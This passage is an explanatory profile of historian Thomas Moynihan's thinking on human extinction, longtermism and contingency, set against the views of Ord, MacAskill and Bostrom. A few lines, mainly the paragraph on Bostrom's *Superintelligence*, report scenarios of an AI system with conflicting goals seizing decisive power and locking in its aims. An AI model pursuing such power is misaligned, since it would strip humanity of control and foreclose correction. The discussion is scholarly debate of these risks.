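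For a time Moynihan cared about extinction for Kantian reasons, which his 2020 argument still reflects. He then moved towards consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on its results. He told 80,000 Hours that impartial value and the perspective of the universe were "the kickers". On progress, he cited William James's distinction between people who think it inevitable and "meliorists", who think it only possible, and he sympathised with the meliorists.

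By 2021 Moynihan had accepted both effective altruism and longtermism, though he said longtermism "gelled with me more naturally". It is less clear how strong a version of longtermism he held. In 2020 he had said that preventing history-ending disasters "should be our priority", which is close to the claim that the long-term future is *the* key priority. But he also called work on other causes "utterly legitimate", and he didn't say how much money or effort should go to preventing extinction.

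His new outlook made him unhappy with part of *X-Risk*. He told 80,000 Hours that the book doesn't separate the simple idea that humans could die out from the more recent idea of existential risk, which includes the expected value of all the generations that might follow. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By that measure, even a small chance of extinction can matter enormously if the future is long enough.

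### A huge but finite future

Moynihan thinks it matters that the future is finite, as well as how long it is. Suppose *T* generations are still to come, each with the same amount of good, *v*. The future then holds *Tv* in total, and a catastrophe after *k* generations destroys (*T* − *k*)*v* of it. If *T* is huge, so is the loss. But if time is endless and every lost civilisation eventually returns, the total is infinite with or without a catastrophe, so preventing one seems to achieve nothing.

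Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that people began to talk seriously about maximising future value only once they saw the future as large but limited. For example, after physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics, the inventor Nikola Tesla said that the greatest problem of science was how to increase the flow of solar energy through civilisation.

Moynihan makes the argument most fully in *The bookends of time*, a February 2025 essay for *Aeon*. He describes how scientists gradually found beginnings and ends for things that people had thought eternal. In the 1770s Buffon heated iron balls, timed their cooling and scaled the results up to the size of the Earth. He concluded that the planet was 74,832 years old and would stay habitable for another 93,291. Darwin later showed why a lost species can't return, since each one needs its own long line of ancestors.

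If the universe were eternal, humans could evolve again around another star. The anthropologist Loren Eiseley saw in 1953 that evidence for the Big Bang removed this comfort. Moynihan concludes that giving up belief in an eternal universe is "galvanising", because what people do now may never be repeated or reversed. He contrasts this view with that of the Roman statesman Cicero, who expected events to keep resetting and so saw little point in trying to leave a durable legacy.

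According to modern physics, the universe may be infinite in extent even if it had a beginning. Bostrom uses the term "infinitarian paralysis" for the worry that, if the universe already contains infinite good and infinite bad, no finite act can change the total. In 2021 Moynihan said he was open to the universe being infinite. He responded to the worry by arguing that people can affect only a finite part of the universe, and that human history involves too many chance events to recur within that part. This position is more careful than the *Aeon* essay, which says it is "now clear humanity lacks the luxury of eternity".

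A choice loses its weight when whatever is lost will be replaced, and an endless future need not bring replacement. If time went on for ever without repeating itself, a species lost today would still be lost for good. A finite universe with thousands of inhabited planets like ours, however, might replace much of what was lost here. Even recurrence doesn't make everyone indifferent. Moynihan mentions Friedrich Nietzsche, who asked people to act as though they would have to repeat each act for ever, which makes a choice seem weightier.

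To illustrate impartial concern for descendants, Moynihan read Wiblin a passage by the economist Francis Edgeworth, an admirer of Sidgwick. Moynihan dates the passage to around the 1870s. In it, Edgeworth pictured the generations as "wave propagating wave, onward through all time", with each a small part of the whole and passing something on to the next. He asked how much each generation should contribute to make the total joy across all of them as great as possible.

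Moynihan contrasts this with older ways of caring about posterity. A pharaoh who built a pyramid wanted to impress the future, which Moynihan calls "the dead hand of the past". Others cared about their descendants as continuations of their own family or clan. In Edgeworth's sum, it makes no difference whose descendants future people are or how much they resemble the living. The *TANK* essay also quotes a passage from 1874 in which Sidgwick had gone further and called allowing human extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view.

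Edgeworth's picture also shows why Moynihan needs the future to be finite. If the waves roll on "through all time", the sum of joy may be infinite whatever each generation contributes, so there is no greatest total to aim for. Counting every generation's joy impartially can also require people alive now to give up a great deal, because a small benefit to each of a vast number of generations could outweigh a large sacrifice by one.

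### His writing since 2022

In 2021, Moynihan was planning a large book on the origins of longtermism. It has not come out under its working title, but he has published on several of the questions it was meant to cover.

Moynihan's book chapter *Making history cosmic, making cosmic history* (2022) is about the idea that the cosmos itself could gain from human survival. It traces the suggestion that life could make the universe richer by spreading to the stars. This would be a lasting change only if it might not happen otherwise, so the chapter again depends on opportunities being limited.

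By late 2024, his profile at CSER described his later project on lasting harm to life on Earth. It also says that people should remember how much worldviews change so that they can assess what they "might yet be missing" about what must be done. This is close to his 2020 argument from option value, though the profile doesn't use that term.

By May 2025 he had written an essay for *Noema* magazine about whether people are unintentionally building an artificial "world brain" out of global networks. He told Radio New Zealand that individuals would lose some of their autonomy in such a system, if it is possible, much as single cells did when they became parts of larger organisms. He quoted Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction this century but gave none of his own.

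If things go well, Moynihan expects people to cooperate with AI systems that change them, so that "our interests will transform in turn". He doesn't expect a final utopia, which fits his wish to keep history going without knowing where it leads. But if value is something people discover, some of those changed interests could be mistakes, and he doesn't say how anyone would recognise the mistakes.

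His essays for Big Think are mostly histories of science for general readers. Their subjects include fears of comets, the belief that dinosaurs lived on Venus, and philosophers who expected evolution to produce minds far greater than ours. Going by the site's one-line summaries, the essays continue the work of *X-Risk* more than they argue for giving any issue priority.

The most substantial result so far is Moynihan's short Cambridge University Press book, *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* (2026). It traces how people came to see the future as undecided, from early humans through the medieval Islamic thinker al-Ghazālī to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. He calls the realisation that far more is possible than will ever happen "Deep Possibility". This is the direct opposite of plenitude, and he says it is what "makes history matter".

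In a video abstract for the book, Moynihan argues that an act matters only if its consequences are contingent, meaning that they would not have happened anyway. The act matters more the longer its consequences last, and most if nobody can reverse them. He applies this to nuclear waste, climate disruption, resource extraction and mass extinction, which could alter the Earth's biosphere for ever.

Contingency and permanence don't determine whether a change is good or bad, so he still needs an account of value like the one he gave in 2021. They also may not distinguish important acts from trivial ones. In the Radio New Zealand interview, he cited Edward Lorenz's discovery, made with weather simulations in the 1960s, that tiny changes can lead to completely different futures. If that is true of history, stopping for a coffee could change the future as permanently as destroying a species. The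 difference is that people can foresee much of the harm in destroying a species, but his list doesn't include foresight.

Moynihan has mostly stopped using longtermist terms to describe his own work. The word "longtermism" does not appear in his CSER biography, his Big Think biography, the publisher's summary of the 2026 book or his video abstract. He writes instead about contingency, indelible change and, in his biography at The New Centre, the "horizon of consequence". "Existential risk" still appears mainly in descriptions of his earlier research and in the name of his Cambridge institute.

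Moynihan's view has changed less in substance than in wording. He still holds that present acts could shape an immense future and that the irreversible ones matter most. But he now writes more about the whole biosphere than about humanity's potential, which fits the importance he gave to moral patients in 2021. He doesn't appear to have publicly reaffirmed or renounced longtermism since then.

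## Where he differs from Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom

Moynihan agrees with Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom that preventing human extinction is enormously important. He has pointed out only one difference himself, which concerns the reasons for caring about it. The differences over probabilities, recovery and moral progress are inferences from their separate statements. No public argument between Moynihan and any of the three is known.

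### Counting lives and taking responsibility

In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill illustrated the moral importance of future people with the example of a hiker who drops glass on a trail. If someone will cut themselves on it in 100 years, the hiker still has every reason to pick it up, even though the victim may not have been born yet. MacAskill also estimated that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, there will be about 1,000 future people for every person alive today.

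When far more people may live in the future than are alive now, small changes in the probability of extinction matter a great deal. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and 8 trillion are still to come. One programme would certainly save 1 million people now. Another would save nobody now but would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Its expected value is 8 trillion × 1/1,000,000, or 8 million future lives, eight times as many as the first programme would save.

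Bostrom takes this reasoning much further. In a sentence quoted by the research centre global dis:connect, he valued reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

The calculation gives a life that might never begin the same weight as one already under way. MacAskill accepts that preventing extinction doesn't benefit future people in the ordinary sense, since it only allows them to exist. He replies that everyone thinks it bad to create a life of pure suffering, so it should be good to create a flourishing one. He is less sure how to value tiny probabilities of enormous amounts of good, and admitted in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that there was "no good theoretical understanding" of how to do so.

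Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus in 2020 that many people care about existential risk because of the future consequences, a reason he called "utterly convincing and compelling". But he also gave another reason, which he draws from the Enlightenment, that anyone who accepts "ever greater accountability" for their actions will come to worry about extinction.

The calculation is for deciding how much to sacrifice for a small reduction in risk, and this second argument gives no way to do that.

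Bostrom and Moynihan both talk about humanity growing up, but they mean different things. Bostrom uses "technological maturity" for a state in which a civilisation is as safe and as productive as physics allows. Moynihan borrows the Enlightenment idea of maturity as taking responsibility for one's own beliefs and institutions, which a civilisation could fail to do even if it were technologically mature.

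By 2021 Moynihan had moved closer to Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom, and regretted that *X-Risk* hadn't properly separated the idea of extinction from expected-value reasoning about it. He told 80,000 Hours that people had thought about extinction for a couple of centuries but had studied it seriously for only a couple of decades. He credited Bostrom with creating the field "almost single-handedly" by applying economics, evolutionary science and analytic philosophy to questions that others had left to science fiction. He said people outside longtermist circles often asked him why anyone would want a universe with more value in it, and he hoped to trace where the idea of maximising value came from.

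### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. The figure includes catastrophes other than extinction, so the chance of extinction alone would be lower. He attributed almost two-thirds of the risk to AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. He assumed people would make serious efforts to reduce the risks, and thought carrying on as usual would roughly double the total risk.

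In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reviewed how the main risks had changed. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, while the risk of nuclear war had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. The COVID-19 pandemic had exposed weak institutions but sped up work on vaccines. No revised estimate of the total risk from Ord has been found.

Moynihan is not known to have put a figure on existential risk. When Anti-Apocalyptus asked him for the most urgent risks, he asked whether "urgent" meant most probable or most certain to be fatal. He then named human-made risks, including nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI. He also called for more research on problems such as misinformation and political instability, which may not threaten humanity on their own but could make a catastrophe more likely.

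Moynihan doesn't object to such estimates in principle. In the 1770s, the French astronomer Lalande estimated that a comet whose path crosses the Earth's had a one in 73,000 chance of hitting it. This is the earliest estimate Moynihan has found for a disaster that could end humanity. Lalande based his odds on observation. Moynihan has also defended estimates like Ord's, which express a degree of belief, because they show how large people think one risk is compared with another.

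Ord's longtermist case depends on this century's high risk being temporary. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity would survive for only about five more centuries on average, and most of the trillions of possible future people would never exist. On what MacAskill calls the "Time of Perils" view, technology has advanced faster than wisdom, but either wisdom will catch up or people will spread to other planets and become harder to wipe out.

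Moynihan's talk of maturity implies something similar. He told 80,000 Hours that Ord had suggested to him that humanity is in a kind of adolescence, having only just realised how much harm and good it can do. Most adolescents grow up, but there is no other known civilisation from which to estimate how often a species does.

### Whether this is the most influential time

If the danger is temporary, the present could be the hinge of history. MacAskill argued in 2020 that it probably isn't. He measured how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do then by spending a given amount of money or effort directly rather than investing it. This definition is meant to help longtermists decide whether to spend or invest. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so they should spend it now only if the present offers exceptional opportunities.

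MacAskill first argued that if 100 trillion people are still to come, a person with no special information has a one in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. To raise that to one in ten, they would need evidence about 10 million times more likely if they were in that group than if they weren't. He compared this with a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, whose result is about three times more likely if its hypothesis is true than if it is false. The arguments about AI and engineered viruses were informal, and he didn't see how they could be millions of times stronger than such a trial.

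He also thought the conclusion should make people suspicious of their own reasoning. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. People easily overrate the importance of the events around them. For example, in ancient China, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals, saying this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

MacAskill's second argument is that if scientific and moral understanding keeps improving, people in later centuries will be better placed to do good than those alive now. A well-educated European in 1600 couldn't have known about most existential risks, might have believed in werewolves, and probably regarded slavery as natural. Such a person would have done more good by leaving money to people today than by spending it.

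MacAskill granted that the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, so one person or group can affect all of it, and economic growth can't stay this fast for long. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. But these facts would make the next few centuries unusual too. Ord questioned the starting odds and proposed a method that assigns early people a higher chance of being the most influential. MacAskill objected that its results depend too much on which group of people one counts.

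Moynihan suggested in 2021 that the current generation might be the first to have "influence based on intentional and informed decision". The disciples of Jesus changed the world enormously, but they wanted to hasten its end and had no idea of an open future that their choices could shape. He called the suggestion "quite a strong claim", said he wasn't fully confident in it, and wanted to do more research.

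Moynihan and MacAskill can both be right, because the first informed generation need not be the most influential one. MacAskill's definition of influence also supports Moynihan's claim, because it makes influence depend on knowledge. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, and he calls such a moment "pivotal" but not influential.

The two claims would conflict if early choices were very hard to undo. Moynihan worried about this when he said the first informed generation must avoid harmful "founders' effects". If such effects are common, the first generation to act deliberately might also be the most influential. It is also unclear which generation was first. Moynihan dates impartial concern for distant descendants to the 1870s, and MacAskill thinks some technological risks were already knowable by 1970.

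MacAskill has since changed his mind and now thinks humanity is entering one of its most critical periods. One chapter of his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours is titled "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a much shorter time. They expect this to bring new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races to seize resources in space.

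In 2020 MacAskill had already called rapid progress the strongest argument for the hinge of history, so he seems to have given the same argument more weight since then. This brings him closer to Ord. Moynihan's claim is about what people understand, so it doesn't depend on how soon powerful AI arrives.

### Whether intelligence or civilisation would return

How much is lost in a catastrophe depends on whether anyone would replace what it destroyed. According to Moynihan, people have long taken comfort in the idea that another species would take humanity's place, most often monkeys, though some writers proposed weasels, dogs or lizards. He told Anti-Apocalyptus that thinkers from the philosopher Denis Diderot to the astronomer Edwin Hubble expected intelligence to evolve again, usually with little evidence. Biologists began to challenge this expectation seriously in the twentieth century,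 among them Stephen Jay Gould, who wrote in 1989 that "Homo sapiens is an entity, not a tendency".

Only one species on Earth has developed science. People can observe the history that led to it only because that history produced them, so it may have gone unusually quickly or well. Moynihan allowed that evolution would probably produce intelligence again given enough time, but this could take far longer than the life of a star.

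He has similar doubts about whether civilisation would recover from a collapse. He recalled the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that humanity would take about 20,000 years to return to its present state. Moynihan called this in many ways a safe inference, because history shows that the route is possible, but not that it is probable.

Despite these doubts, Moynihan thinks humanity would probably recover from some collapses. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours imagined a nuclear war that left hundreds of millions of people alive, and was about 90% confident that they would eventually recover if no other catastrophe struck. Moynihan said he was "on the same page" and didn't think the survivors would remain subsistence farmers for ever.

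MacAskill reaches much the same conclusion. In a 2020 paper he thought recovery "very likely" even if an asteroid destroyed advanced civilisation, and he returned to the subject in the extinction and collapse chapters of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). People invented farming independently in several places and then took only thousands of years to reach industry, a short time in the life of a mammal species. Survivors would also have fuel, since a single American coal mine holds more recoverable coal than the whole world used between 1770 and 1830. But MacAskill also wrote in the 2020 paper that people have a "very poor understanding" of how likely recovery would be, which is close to Moynihan's complaint about overconfidence.

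The evidence about farming is stronger than the evidence about science. Modern science became an established institution only once, in Europe, and Moynihan thinks a grand future depends on it. Survivors would have some books and ruins to learn from, which the first scientists did not have, so he wanted researchers to find out how much knowledge and infrastructure a disaster would have to destroy before recovery became unlikely.

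In the earlier example, 8 trillion people were still to come. If a collapse leaves a 90% chance of full recovery, the expected loss is a tenth of that, 800 billion lives, while extinction loses all 8 trillion. A delay of 20,000 years matters much less, because the future in the example lasts for hundreds of thousands of years. Anyone who thinks another species would take over and live equally good lives should also count extinction as a smaller loss. Moynihan's history weakens that belief, and so strengthens the case for giving extinction priority.

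### Converging or contingent values

Moynihan's view of moral progress is harder to reconcile with MacAskill's. In 2021 Moynihan thought that moral inquiry was converging on impartial value. In his argument about the European of 1600, MacAskill also assumes that people have learned a good deal about morality and will learn more. But in *What We Owe the Future*, he stresses how easily values could have turned out differently, and argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable.

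MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people can improve the long-term future either by making sure there is one or by giving it better values. He doesn't think everything gets locked in. He had looked for inferior technologies that persisted only because they came first, and found "approximately zero" plausible examples. Even the QWERTY keyboard isn't clearly worse than its rival, and a civilisation with millions of years ahead could easily switch. Values may be harder to replace, because people who hold bad ones usually don't want to give them up.

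In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described an extreme form of lock-in. He argued that the first machine far more intelligent than humans might gain decisive power. "Its goals would then determine how humanity's cosmic endowment will be used," he wrote, where the endowment is all the resources within reach in the universe. He called the arrival of such machines "probably the last challenge we will ever face". Such lock-in would prevent the moral discoveries that Moynihan expects. He told Anti-Apocalyptus in 2020 that moral discoveries as great as the discovery of extinction still lay ahead.

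MacAskill has since focused more on the quality of the future. In *Better Futures*, an essay series Forethought published in August 2025, he argues that humanity could survive and still achieve only a small part of the good it is capable of. He doubts that people will converge on the right values without deliberate effort. In January 2026, he and Guive Assadi wrote an essay titled *Beyond Existential Risk*.

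Moynihan's own work gives these doubts some support. In the interview where he said that values were converging, he also said that people overestimate how often ideas and technologies would reappear if history were rerun. He could answer that true ideas are different, because inquiry pushes people towards them from many starting points. But he also told 80,000 Hours that the hardest ideas tend to appear once and then spread because they work. If impartial ethics spread that way, its present popularity is weak evidence about whether another history would have produced it.

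The disagreement affects what longtermists should do. If people will reach good values as long as they keep inquiring, then preventing extinction and protecting free inquiry may be enough. If people could settle permanently on bad values, it also matters who holds power when lock-in becomes possible and what they believe. Moynihan did include lock-in among the questions he wanted historians to study. His 2026 book on contingency also brings him closer to MacAskill, although he doesn't appear to have withdrawn his claim that values converge.
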